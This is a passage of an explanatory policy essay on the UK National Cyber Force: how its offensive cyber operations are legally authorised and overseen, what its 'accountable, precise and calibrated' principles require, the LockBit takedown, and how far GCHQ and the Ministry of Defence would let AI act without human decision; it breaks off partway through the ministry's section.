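# The UK National Cyber Force's "responsible cyber power" doctrine and artificial intelligence

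## What is the National Cyber Force, and who authorises its operations?

The National Cyber Force (NCF) runs the United Kingdom's offensive cyber operations. Its staff come from four bodies: GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber security agency; the Ministry of Defence; the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl; and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6), which recruits and runs agents. The government created the force in 2020 and discloses little about what it does. The force's fullest public account is *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) (the 2023 paper), in which it promises to be "accountable", "precise" and "calibrated". The 2023 paper does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), and GCHQ's own 2021 paper on the ethics of AI does not cover offensive operations. Any estimate of how much of an operation the UK might hand to a machine therefore has to start with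 who approves operations and how precisely the document they sign must describe what happens next.

### What counts as an offensive cyber operation

In an offensive cyber operation, the operator adds, deletes or manipulates data on an adversary's systems to produce an effect that may be physical (a machine stops), virtual (a website disappears) or cognitive (a commander stops trusting the screen). Officials also call this a "cyber effects operation". The definition comes from the government's 2022 National Cyber Strategy, and *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that the NCF paid for, uses it too. However, Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry, who wrote the collection's chapter on law, found no authoritative definition and confined themselves mainly to destructive operations.

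A spy who breaks into a network wants to copy what is there and leave everything running, whereas an offensive operation is meant to change something. Defence differs from offence mainly in where it happens. Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues (2021) note in *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* that defenders can usually keep to British networks, where the government can expect help, while offensive operations take place wholly or partly on foreign or hostile ones. In practice these activities overlap. An operator who means to disable a server usually has to get inside and study it first, much as a spy would, but British law treats the studying and the disabling quite differently.

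### From GCHQ to Samlesbury

GCHQ began offensive cyber work before the Ministry of Defence, drawing on its long experience of breaking into computer networks for intelligence. Devanny and colleagues describe its "effects" work, the use of the same skills to disrupt, as always secondary to intelligence collection. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, exists to use force when necessary. In September 2013 the UK became the first country to admit that it was developing offensive cyber capabilities. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence reportedly began a joint effort, the National Offensive Cyber Programme, in 2014. By 2017 the Defence Secretary had said publicly that the UK routinely used offensive cyber against Daesh (Islamic State) in Iraq and Syria.

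Devanny and colleagues cite a "long and difficult battle" between the two organisations over who had authority for particular operations. In September 2018, six months after the Salisbury attack, the government pledged £250 million to replace the programme with a single force, which would grow from 500 people to 2,000. The Prime Minister announced on 19 November 2020 that the NCF was operational, and the target became 3,000 people by 2030.

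The NCF is a partnership rather than an agency. It is not part of GCHQ, and it answers jointly to the Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary. Neil Ashdown, in the opening chapter of the collection by MacColl and colleagues, calls it "the ultimate fudge" and notes that it lacks even its own email domain. He means this partly as praise, since a small national security establishment can make such compromises on trust and without a public fight. The drawback is that outsiders have to trace the force's powers through its parent organisations.

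The force is no longer small or provisional. The journalist Martin (2026) reports in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* that King Charles III opened its headquarters near the Lancashire village of Samlesbury on 16 November 2026, and that the government has committed £5 billion to the force through 2030. Its first commander, James Babbage, came from GCHQ and was succeeded in October 2023 by Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, who came from the armed forces. *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) reports that a third commander took over in September 2026. Officials had not publicly named the new commander by the time the headquarters opened in November.

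The NCF says it carries out operations "on a daily basis"; it does not hold its capabilities in reserve for a crisis. In the press release accompanying the 2023 paper, it listed some of the kinds of operations it conducts: protecting military deployments, disrupting terrorist groups, countering state disinformation, reducing foreign interference in elections and removing child sexual abuse material from public parts of the internet. Because operations are so frequent, the process by which ministers approve them has to work as routine administration.

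### One operation, from priority to signature

A National Cyber Force (NCF) operation, such as stopping a terrorist group abroad from publishing a video, starts with priorities from the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that the Prime Minister chairs. Officials from several departments turn those priorities into requirements, which ministers endorse. NCF planners then settle the campaign's objectives and resources, refine the intelligence and technical tools, and write an operational plan with a risk assessment. The NCF describes several approval stages at which officials weigh feasibility, benefit and risk, and lawyers advise on domestic and international law before anyone makes a decision. In an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict also applies.

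The NCF relies on GCHQ's legal powers, so its operations must fall within GCHQ's functions under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. The Act allows GCHQ to monitor and "interfere with" communications equipment, but only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. About half of the NCF's staff are military, and the Act can cover them too because, under section 3, any armed forces unit that the Secretary of State requires to assist GCHQ counts as GCHQ for the purposes of the Act.

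At this point the operation probably needs two kinds of permission. To break into the group's server and look around, the NCF needs a warrant under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* that covers interfering with equipment to obtain communications or other information. An intelligence service must have this warrant when the intrusion would otherwise be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and has a connection with the British Islands. An operator working in Lancashire provides that connection, wherever the server is. The Secretary of State personally decides whether to issue the warrant. Except in urgent cases, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect.

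Different rules apply to disabling the server, because which Act applies depends on the operation's purpose. The government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2018) gives the example of a security camera. An agency that hacks the camera to copy its footage needs a warrant under the 2016 Act. If it hacks the camera to switch it off, it can rely on the 1994 Act, even if it collects some footage in the process. The most relevant part of the 1994 Act is section 7, which removes criminal and civil liability in the UK for authorised acts done abroad. It also covers acts done in Britain against equipment that the operator believes to be overseas. By 2019, GCHQ was relying on section 7 for operations that do not acquire data, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, published by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

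A section 7 authorisation needs the Secretary of State's signature and lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. In an urgent case a senior official may sign with the minister's express agreement, and the authorisation then expires at the end of the fifth working day after the day of signature. Sections 5 to 7 do not require a judge's approval. The NCF accurately describes its activities as subject to "judicial oversight", but for the disruptive part of an operation that oversight comes afterwards, although a judge may well have approved the reconnaissance that made it possible.

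Armed forces operations in wartime may not need an equipment interference warrant. The code commits the Ministry of Defence to seek one where its staff could commit a computer misuse offence with a British connection and have no clear defence, for example because combatant immunity might not apply. Where that immunity clearly applies, the ministry is not bound by this commitment.

### Can a minister approve a whole class of acts?

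The statutes differ considerably, but none requires a minister to approve every target by name. Such a requirement would make a tool that chose its own targets unlawful almost by definition.

Section 5 of the 1994 Act is the strictest. A warrant under it authorises action "specified in the warrant" against specified property, and the minister must find the action proportionate. In January 2021 the High Court held that ministers could not use section 5 to issue general warrants for hacking (UK Human Rights Blog, *General Warrants to Hack Computers Unlawful*, 2021). Privacy International, the campaign group that brought the case, reports that the court drew on the common law's long aversion to general warrants and objected to how much discretion they left to the agents who carried them out. A judge with that objection would probably also object to leaving the discretion to software.

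Equipment interference warrants are looser. Section 101 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows a single warrant to cover the equipment of a group with a common purpose, equipment in a particular place, or equipment that anyone may be using for "activities of a particular description".

Section 7, on which disruptive operations abroad mostly depend, is looser still. An authorisation may cover a particular act, "acts of a description specified in the authorisation" or any acts people undertake in the course of a specified operation. The minister may limit it to particular persons or persons of a certain description, but does not have to. In its annual report for 2017, IPCO summarised the power as covering either a specific act or a range of activities. The 2021 judgment was about section 5. The argument that succeeded in that case would be harder to make about section 7, because Parliament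 expressly allowed section 7 authorisations to cover classes of acts.

So a minister could lawfully sign one authorisation, valid for six months, to disrupt any overseas server that a given terrorist group uses to publish its material, without listing the servers. Nothing in the 1994 Act requires a person to pick each one. On this reading, the Act would allow a tool to select targets that fit the authorised description.

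Before signing, the minister must be satisfied that the acts will be necessary for GCHQ's functions, that arrangements exist to prevent anything beyond what is necessary, and that the "nature and likely consequences" of the acts will be reasonable. Someone must therefore be able to tell the minister in advance what the tool is likely to do. The minister could approve a program that behaves predictably within a narrow description, but would have no basis for approving one whose makers cannot forecast its behaviour, however good its average results. The minister can also attach conditions, such as requiring an officer to confirm each target, but these would normally be secret.

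One provision in section 7 shows that the Act was drafted with people in mind. If a target device turns out to be in Britain, the section continues to protect the operator until the end of the fifth working day after the day on which the mistake "first appears to a member" of SIS or GCHQ. Read literally, this means the five days would not begin if a program detected the mistake but did not alert anyone.

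### Who can examine an operation afterwards

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner sees the NCF's work most closely. The Commissioner's inspectors visit GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, and at GCHQ they have read section 7 casework and the internal approvals behind it. The IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the ministry in 2024, and a new framework that helps inspectors spot uses of AI that fall within their remit. It also records that in 2023 the then Foreign Secretary refused to let the Commissioner see certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner did not obtain them until September 2024. The Foreign Secretary is one of the two ministers who answer for the NCF. The Commissioner's remit is also tied to the statutory powers, so inspectors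 might have little to inspect if a military operation needed no warrant.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, examines policy, spending and administration more than individual cases. Its members routinely see highly classified material and set their own programme of work. The ISC's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organisations that the committee oversees, including GCHQ, SIS and Defence Intelligence. The NCF is not listed separately, although the 2023 paper names the committee as the NCF's parliamentary overseer. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can generally examine a particular operation only after it has ended, unless the Prime Minister asks it to do so sooner or the agency volunteers the information.

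The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court whose jurisdiction includes the NCF, hears claims from people who believe that the agencies have unlawfully used covert powers against them. The tribunal relies on people to complain, but the NCF sometimes intends that its targets should not realise an operation is causing their problems, and a person who blames a faulty server is unlikely to bring a claim. Campaign groups can partly fill this gap by challenging general practices, as Privacy International did over hacking warrants.

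### Where the UK stands on international law

A minister's signature settles liability only in Britain. Hüsch and Coventry, in the volume by MacColl and colleagues, warn contractors that a British warrant doesn't protect them under the criminal law of the country they hack, which could matter if they travel abroad. They also warn that no government can exclude liability under international law. There is disagreement about what international law forbids.

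The British view is comparatively permissive. In a speech in May 2018 the Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty is a basic principle of international order but denied that it creates a separate rule against entering another state's computer systems. He did recognise the ban on intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide. Suella Braverman, Attorney General in May 2022, kept to that position and gave examples of areas where coercive cyber operations could be unlawful: energy supply, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes such as elections. As Devanny and colleagues summarise the 2018 speech, a state may defend itself against a cyber operation that causes, or imminently threatens, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. It may also take countermeasures against lesser unlawful acts, without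 using force and, in the British view, without always giving notice first.

France sets a much lower threshold. In a 2019 paper on international law in cyberspace, its armed forces ministry said that a state may violate French sovereignty, whether or not it uses coercion, by penetrating French systems without permission or by producing effects on French territory through digital means.

If the terrorist group's video were on a rented server near Paris, the French government could call deleting it a breach of sovereignty. On the British view, the deletion would not by itself break international law, because it would not coerce France. The British position gives the NCF more freedom to operate, but it also leaves the UK with no sovereignty rule to invoke when a foreign service enters British networks without coercion.

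## What do "accountable, precise and calibrated" require of an operation?

British law and the British reading of international law give the National Cyber Force (NCF) wide discretion, which the force says it narrows by designing its operations to be accountable, precise and calibrated. It explains each principle in only one to three sentences. "Accountable" mostly restates duties the force already has. "Precise" and "calibrated" place greater demands on planners and are harder for outsiders to check.

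### What each principle rules out

An accountable operation is legal and ethical, in line with domestic and international law and "our national values". The legal requirement rules out operations that lack the authorisations and warrants that statutes require and, in an armed conflict, attacks that the law of armed conflict forbids. The ethical requirement should rule out more, because the NCF describes a "strong ethical component" in its planning, meant to ensure that a lawful operation is also the right thing to do. However, the NCF gives no example of a lawful operation that it rejected on ethical grounds. According to The Record's *UK says its offensive cyber operations are ‘accountable, precise, and calibrated’*, academics who attended the launch in April 2023 welcomed the paper but regretted its lack of specific examples, both of operations and of the ethical component.

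Outsiders can check the legal part in outline, since the statutes are public and inspectors read the files. But two of the six experts who responded in *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, published by the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), had doubts. Dan Lomas observed that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had been quiet about the force, and asked what would happen when defence business clashed with the Foreign Secretary's usual duties. Pia Hüsch argued that the promise to obey international law needs more detail, since many other states reject the British view of sovereignty.

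A precise operation depends on "a deep understanding of the cyber environment" and on careful timing and targeting. That would rule out malware that spreads by itself to machines nobody selected, and attacks like Russia's on communication satellites. That attack, made when Russia invaded Ukraine, accidentally disrupted nearly 6,000 wind turbines in Germany. The Economist's *Cyberwarfare is all in the mind, says Britain* (2023) gives the satellite example alongside an interview with James Babbage, then the NCF's commander. Babbage said that Russian psychological operations tend to aim at whole populations, whereas the NCF aims at decision-makers and usually quite small groups.

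Outsiders could detect a breach of this principle more easily than they could confirm compliance, because an operation that strays from its target leaves broken machines behind. But someone would also have to trace the damage to Britain, and Babbage told The Economist that adversaries "aren't very good at identifying and attributing" British activity. The absence of any known British accident is therefore weak evidence that the NCF has kept to the principle.

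For an operation to be calibrated, planners must assess its impact in context, including whether it might escalate or calm a conflict. They must also monitor it after launch and respond quickly when circumstances change. Even if an attack would work perfectly, they must consider how the other side will interpret it. Switching off a state's air-defence radar for an hour, for example, might convince its government that bombers are on their way. Outsiders can hardly test this principle because it concerns the quality of the planners' judgement, which an operation's outcome does not reliably show. They would need to see the risk assessment, which is secret.

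Charl van der Walt and three colleagues at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, writing in the collection edited by MacColl and colleagues, take calibration to mean that effects should be "reversible where possible". The NCF's 2023 paper makes no such promise and expressly keeps destructive operations as an option.

### Four stages, and tools that behave

The NCF divides its planning into four stages, which the operation against a terrorist group's video can again illustrate:

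- **Define.** Along with objectives and resources, planners settle what would count as success, such as keeping the video offline for the three days around an anniversary.
- **Develop.** They prepare the tools, the plan and its risk assessment, and coordinate with other government plans.
- **Deliver.** They finalise the authorisations, then deploy the capability.
- **Impact and assessment.** They measure the result, review it and report.

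The authorisations come late, when the plan and the tool already exist, so the people approving the operation should be able to see what they are approving. Technical reconnaissance continues during the operation, which calibration requires so that planners can respond to changes. The NCF says it also learns from proposals that never went ahead. It acknowledges that an operation that took a long time to plan may need "rapid real-time decision making" at launch. It says responsibility for sign-off is clear at every point, but does not publish who holds it.

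The force also commits itself to capabilities that are "predictable and controllable", with risks proportionate to the outcome it needs. It does not define these words, but on an ordinary reading they mean different things. A tool is predictable if its makers can say beforehand what it will do on the target's system, and controllable if its operators can steer or stop it once it is running. Malware that always deletes the same files but cannot be stopped after launch is predictable but not controllable. A tool that operators can reliably switch off is still unpredictable if its effects vary from one machine to the next.

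The way the NCF builds its tools makes this commitment somewhat harder to keep. Threats often appear too quickly for it to build something from scratch, so it prefers reusable "blocks of capability" that it can use against many different targets with minimal tailoring. But a tool's behaviour depends partly on the target system, and a block that worked as intended on one network may have unexpected effects on another. The NCF therefore has to use reconnaissance to learn how each target differs, and the commitment is probably most at risk when an urgent operation leaves little time for this.

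### Why degrade a system that you could destroy?

The NCF says it aims to change how adversaries behave by exploiting their reliance on digital technology. Under its doctrine of cognitive effect, it seeks an advantage by affecting what adversaries perceive and how much they trust their data and equipment, which weakens their ability to plan and act.

The NCF says that, in its experience, it can often achieve the greatest cognitive effect by impairing systems over a period, partly because adversaries can sometimes quickly replace what they have lost. *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory* (Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman, 2023) calls this a "bend-but-do not-break approach", and Babbage called it "tilting the playing field imperceptibly". When a headquarters' network goes dead, the staff know that something is badly wrong and can move to another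 network or buy new equipment. If messages merely arrive late and files sometimes contain errors, they may blame hackers, the software or each other. They keep using the system but trust it less, and they lose time hunting for faults. The Economist cites British operations against Islamic State in 2016–17, which hampered the group's communications and also made its operatives distrust the orders they received.

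The doctrine involves some deception, though the NCF distinguishes its work from large-scale disinformation. "Our currency really is the truth," Babbage said, adding that truthfulness matters more as the audience grows. That leaves room to mislead a few people, such as a commander whose screen shows data an operator has manipulated.

Rory Cormac, a historian on the RUSI panel, traced the idea to the "pinprick" operations that Clement Attlee discussed at the start of the Cold War and to a 1960s programme that covertly exposed information to sow confusion and paranoia. The precedents also include a failed attempt by MI6 in the 1950s to provoke a purge in the Soviet leadership.

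Erica Lonergan, on the same panel, praised the NCF for being realistic about the limits of cyber operations, but thought that the doctrine rested on "untested and underspecified assumptions". She questioned whether confusing adversaries would make them behave as Britain wants. A commander who no longer trusts the radar might hold back, or might shoot first. She also pointed to a trade-off between deniability and signalling, because adversaries who believe they have a software fault will not take it as a warning from Britain. This may matter little to the NCF, which claims only a supporting role for cyber operations in deterrence. Tim Stevens, another of the six, thought it right to drop the threat of punishment by cyber means. In his reading, the NCF practises a kind of deterrence by denial, by making hostile activity harder to carry out.

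### Operation Cronos

The NCF generally does not acknowledge its operations, so Monica Kello and Richard Harknett, in the collection edited by MacColl and colleagues, illustrate the doctrine with a police operation. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime, led an international action against LockBit, then the world's most prolific ransomware group. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. LockBit supplied the software to "affiliates", who carried out the attacks and gave it a share of the proceeds. The group had hit more than 2,500 victims and extorted over $500 million.

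Kello and Harknett attribute the operation's success to "friction", meaning deliberate interference with an adversary's normal functioning, at three levels. The NCA began at the technical level, getting into LockBit's systems and staying there unnoticed while it planned. It then seized the platform on which affiliates built their attacks and the "leak site" where the group published stolen data. The NCA and its partners took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained over 1,500 decryption tools.

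LockBit's leaders could no longer communicate securely with their affiliates or coordinate a move to new infrastructure, and the police now held the group's account histories, chat logs and revenue records.

The NCA was most inventive at the psychological level. LockBit's business depended on affiliates believing that it would keep them anonymous and on victims believing that payment would solve their problem. The police revealed the usernames of 194 affiliates and showed that the group had kept data after victims had paid to have it deleted. They also used LockBit's own leak site to run a countdown to the unmasking of its leader. In May 2024 the UK, the United States and Australia named the leader as Dmitry Khoroshev and imposed sanctions on him. LockBit's leader, who had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, has denied being Khoroshev.

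Kello and Harknett write that LockBit "never recovered effectively". Within a week it had a new leak site, but filled it with victims from earlier attacks. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) also reports a substantial fall in LockBit's attacks. But the latest counts, in IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026), show 26 and 33 new victims on LockBit's site in consecutive weeks of June 2026, and between four and ten a week from early August. The listings are the criminals' own unverified claims, but the brand is clearly active again.

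Ransomware as a whole also did not decline for long, if it declined at all. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : un été 2026 d’une violence inédite*, reports that activity in July and August 2026 broke all previous records, with two other groups, Qilin and The Gentlemen, in the lead. Kello and Harknett argue that after Cronos the wider market became more fragmented, criminals trusted each other less, and a smaller share of victims paid, all of which could be true even in a record year for attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without Cronos, even though this case is unusually easy to study because the police published what they did and the criminals publish their own tallies.

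The NCA designed Cronos without formal guidance from the NCF's doctrine, and Kello and Harknett conclude that the two organisations discovered the value of cognitive effects independently, although Babbage, one of the NCA officials interviewed for the chapter, had moved there from the NCF. But Cronos has another limitation as evidence for the doctrine, because it worked largely through publicity, while the NCF often wants its targets to suspect nothing. Affiliates had reason to panic because the police announced that they had been inside the system. Cronos is therefore good evidence that an organisation suffers when its members stop trusting it, but much weaker evidence that hidden sabotage will have the same effect.

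### Can the public check any of this?

The NCF's main defence of secrecy follows from the doctrine. If it acknowledged an operation, it would lose "the benefits of ambiguity". For example, a commander who learns that Britain caused the faults will stop blaming the staff. Adversaries might also build better defences. This argument is strong while an operation is running or its tools are still in use, but weaker for operations that ended years ago. Joe Devanny, also writing for RUSI in 2023, suggested that the NCF follow the NCA's example by celebrating some specific successes, and explain how it applies the principles in practice.

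Disclosure alone would not show whether the operations work. The NCF admits in the 2023 paper that measuring their effect is often very hard. It can usually tell whether a piece of technology has stopped working properly, but has more difficulty showing that the adversary achieved less as a result. It says it is developing new methods with partner assessment teams. Harknett and colleagues reply to sceptics that judging operations one at a time is a mistake, because small technical effects accumulate over a campaign and can support arrests, sanctions and diplomacy. That is reasonable, but it makes the doctrine harder to refute, since a defender can describe any disappointing operation as one step in a longer campaign. Harknett and colleagues are also not neutral, as they present the NCF's paper as confirmation of their own theory of cyber conflict.

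Riam Kim-Mcleod's *Licence to Operate* (RUSI, 2026), which takes its title from the NCF's phrase for public acceptance of its work, argues that the NCF should treat transparency as a strategic requirement. Kim-Mcleod accepts that governments have good reasons for secrecy and need not disclose every operation, but argues that regular public discussion would build trust with allies and companies, and might make the British public more resilient to hostile cyber attacks and more willing to accept the risks of offensive operations. The article offers no direct evidence for these effects on the public, and discussing doctrine would not by itself show whether the NCF had kept its principles. Aggregate figures would help more. The NCF could probably publish how many proposals it rejected each year, and on what broad grounds, without exposing targets.

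The NCF has done something to encourage debate. It paid for the 2026 collection and funds the RUSI network that produced it, although the contributors write in their own names. In the closing essays in MacColl and colleagues, Conrad Prince, a former deputy head of GCHQ, asks the force to explain how its thinking has changed since 2023. Andrew Dwyer, an academic, asks it for a clearer account of what the three principles mean in operation.

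### Would the principles hold Britain back in a war?

The harshest criticism in the collection comes from Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos, researchers who have worked at ETH Zurich. They note that cyber operations have never stopped a tank or taken territory, but argue that sustained campaigns could shape the course of a war. They rate several kinds of campaign on how well they comply with the law of armed conflict. Campaigns against strictly military targets generally rate well, and compliance falls as the targets become more civilian. From this, they conclude that the UK's commitment to responsibility "risks becoming a strategic constraint", because its enemies will not hold back in return.

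Their ratings are their own judgements and do not really establish the conclusion. The limits they identify come mostly from the law of armed conflict, which would still bind the UK if the NCF withdrew its principles. In 2023 the force had two military lawyers to advise on that law. In wartime, the principles mainly add careful targeting and attention to escalation, which a commander might want anyway. Prince concedes the broader point that states with few scruples have more options, but thinks that a democracy could not win public permission for such operations without the commitment.

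Dwyer worries more specifically about war. The NCF may become so used to patient peacetime competition that it is unprepared for the speed of a crisis, when armed forces will want to disable military equipment and care less about what the enemy believes. But Emily Goldman, an American cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, considers the British approach fit for future crises and armed conflicts. She also considers it a better practical guide to responsible behaviour than the voluntary norms states have negotiated at the United Nations. Within the NCF, an official writing as "DW" would replace "precise" with "proportionate".

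Van der Walt and his co-authors respond to the related complaint that legal oversight makes Britain slow. They point out that Russia and China also work under constraints. Russian cyber units answer to the Kremlin, and their agencies compete to prove their usefulness to it. China's information warfare force sits directly under the Central Military Commission and is subject to Communist Party discipline. However, these constraints serve political control. An officer who fears the Kremlin's displeasure may still be free to hit a civilian target, so the comparison does not show that the two sides are equally constrained.

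Their second argument is better. Van der Walt and his co-authors admit that the principles currently make operations slower and add paperwork. They also think the principles push operators towards purely technical effects, which are easier to justify and measure. But they attribute much of the delay to checking each narrow action separately. They argue that if ministers and commanders agreed the purpose, limits and standard of evidence in advance, operators could act quickly within them without seeking permission each time. They borrow this from NATO's idea of mission command, in which a commander sets the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. They offer no figures to show that it would speed up cyber operations, and it would require ministers to trust the judgement of the people or systems acting within those limits.

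## What have GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence said about letting AI make decisions?

GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, the two main parent bodies of the National Cyber Force (NCF), have each said how far they would trust software to act within limits that people set. They did so in policies about AI generally. In 2021 GCHQ expected AI to support human decisions, especially decisions about individuals. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence accepted that a weapon might select and attack targets without live supervision, provided that people had set its limits. GCHQ has since moved some way towards the ministry's position, but this shift concerns the defence of British networks.

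### Four commitments and a promised rulebook

GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security* in February 2021, three months after the Prime Minister announced the NCF. In it, GCHQ defines AI as software that can learn to find complex patterns in data, which suits an agency with more material than its analysts can read. GCHQ makes commitments under four headings: fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability, and privacy.

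On fairness, GCHQ promises to be able to show that it has taken steps to minimise bias and has checked its models' outputs for discrimination. Bias can come from skewed training data, a designer's choice of what the software analyses, or the way people use the results. GCHQ uses "empowerment" to mean that AI should give decision-makers better information and more options, without taking decisions away from them or hiding the software's role in those decisions. It promises to train staff to understand the tools they use.

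Transparency is harder because, as GCHQ admits, people cannot always work out which factors a deep-learning model relied on, and such models are often among the most powerful available. GCHQ therefore depends heavily on testing whether a method gives valid and reliable results, and promises to use techniques for explaining a model's output "where appropriate". It wants staff without technical training to be able to read a system's margin of error. It also promises a plan for each system's whole life, since a model that spotted malware well several years ago will probably do worse today. It assesses whether an intrusion on privacy is necessary and proportionate both when it considers using operational data to train or test a model and when it applies the model to such data.

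GCHQ planned to turn these commitments into an AI Ethical Code of Practice, made up of an internal policy for developers and guidance on how to meet it. It also promised training at all levels, more diverse teams and an "escalation mechanism" for reviewing novel or difficult uses of AI. This mechanism would matter most for offensive operations, because a tool that chose for itself how to alter an adversary's systems would surely count as novel. But GCHQ did not say who would review such uses or whether the reviewers could refuse permission. It already had an Ethics Counsellor, a senior civil servant who advises staff and tells the agency's board about emerging concerns.

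Since the code was to be internal, outsiders would struggle to tell whether staff follow it. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in a lecture in May 2026 that the agency was embedding frontier AI in its operations "responsibly and ethically". She does not mention the code, the training or the escalation route in the full text, which appears in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026). The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors are better placed to check whether staff follow the code, because they can audit GCHQ's privacy assessments.

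### Augmented intelligence, and the case for machine speed

GCHQ's central rule is that AI should support decisions without determining them. It calls this "augmented intelligence". Several of its research partners were advocating the same model, including RUSI, whose 2020 review of AI in national security GCHQ had funded. Suppose software searches thousands of accounts and flags one that may belong to the editor of a terrorist group's videos. The software gathers the relevant material, an analyst weighs its conclusion against other evidence, and nothing happens to the account unless a person decides it should. This protects people only if the analyst has the time and information to disagree, which makes GCHQ's promise about margins of error important.

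GCHQ gave a practical reason for the rule. AI could suggest patterns and behavioural clues, but it was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions" based on them. The word "yet" limits this judgement to the software of 2021. GCHQ also predicted that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would not build computers that could truly replace humans. Five years later, Keast-Butler described "increasingly sophisticated agents, and greater system autonomy". GCHQ could therefore drop the rule without contradicting itself if it concluded that the software had become good enough. The argument that someone should answer for a decision about a person would still apply however good the software became. GCHQ comes close to this argument when it says that it must be able to explain its decisions, but it does not give the argument as its reason for augmented intelligence.

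The rule's scope is also unclear. In the paper's summary, GCHQ applies it to AI across the agency. In the chapter that explains the rule, GCHQ discusses predictions about individuals, their behaviour and their motives, and says it expects its approach "in these cases" to resemble augmented intelligence. The summary's version would cover a tool that picked which server to disable, but the chapter's might not.

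GCHQ had good reason to leave some room for AI to act without a human confirming each decision. It argued that many of the areas where it most needs AI have to operate at machine speed, and gave the example of a firewall, the software that controls which traffic may enter a network. A defence system that predicts an attack often has to respond almost instantly, and few analysts would want it to wait for human confirmation. In practice, people decide beforehand what the firewall may block, and the software then handles each case.

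GCHQ's only justification for this is speed, but the firewall example is persuasive for other reasons too. The firewall protects the defender's own network and does one fairly simple thing, and staff can usually restore a wrongly blocked connection. An attacker may need speed just as much, but is working on someone else's network, where mistakes are harder to notice and undo.

### How close the 2021 paper comes to offence

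GCHQ comes closest to discussing offensive operations in its examples of how AI might counter foreign disinformation. It suggests that AI could help identify "troll farms", organisations that employ people to post provocative material, "so that online operations could be mounted to counteract these malicious accounts". The NCF would be an obvious candidate to mount these operations because it counters state disinformation. But GCHQ does not say who would do so, or whether AI would have any further role after identifying the troll farms.

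The paper is similarly vague about malicious software. GCHQ writes that AI could help trace such software to its origin, partly to "take down its sources". It also wants techniques to "detect and block" networks of fake accounts, but does not explain whether a person or a program would do the blocking. Elsewhere in the paper, GCHQ says that it has suppressed Daesh's recruitment propaganda and hindered the group's ability to coordinate attacks, but it never connects that work with AI.

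GCHQ envisaged AI helping to find targets, and neither permitted nor prohibited AI that acts against them. But finding the target is a large part of an operation. If analysts accept nearly everything the software flags, the software in effect determines the target, even though a person approves it.

### Ethics or human rights?

Critics writing on about:intel, a website about intelligence and surveillance, welcomed GCHQ's openness but thought ethics was the wrong foundation for its approach to AI. They argued that ethics can help people think about AI but does not supply a shared definition of harm or a way of dealing with it. GCHQ had said of fairness, for example, that "we all know when we experience it" but would probably find it difficult to define. A developer cannot test software against that description. The critics argued that human rights law offers recognised rights, decades of case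 law on what they mean, and a route to a remedy. A developer could ask which rights a tool affects and whether it violates them, and then change the tool or decide not to use it.

This criticism is convincing on fairness but weaker on privacy. GCHQ ties privacy to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Human Rights Act 1998, and applies that law's tests of necessity and proportionality. To establish necessity, an analyst must show that the activity serves one of the agency's statutory purposes and that there is no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. To establish proportionality, the analyst must weigh the intrusion against the value of what it would yield, and interfere as little as possible. These tests are concrete enough for an inspector to audit. GCHQ has no equivalent for discrimination, which it treats mainly as an ethical matter even though human rights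 law also covers it.

The critics also thought that GCHQ might be reading the necessity test too narrowly. Human rights law requires a measure to be "necessary in a democratic society", but GCHQ's wording suggested to them a simpler test of whether the agency could get the information without the measure. They pointed out that a tool might be the only way to obtain something and still be incompatible with democratic principles. GCHQ's proportionality test would catch some of these cases. An earlier chapter of GCHQ's paper, which the critics do not quote, contains a fuller version of the test, in which the need for a measure must outweigh its impact on "privacy or other rights". But GCHQ was describing interception warrants there, so the passage does not show how it assesses AI.

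GCHQ's tests are probably weakest at catching harm that accumulates. GCHQ notes that some researchers fear several AI systems could together create a greater "cumulative intrusion risk" than each would alone. Weighing each case separately will tend to miss this, because every tool may pass on its own, and GCHQ proposes no test for their combined intrusion.

Neither GCHQ nor its critics were discussing sabotage. The necessity test is whether "the wanted information" could be obtained another way, which makes little sense when an operator wants to wipe a server rather than gather information from it.

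### The Ministry of Defence: control without live supervision

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) covers the use of AI across defence, from back offices to the battlefield. The ministry argues that it can exercise "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always supervising a system in real time, and that insisting on live supervision may needlessly restrict operations. It gives the example of a ship that may need defences able to detect and fire at hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react.

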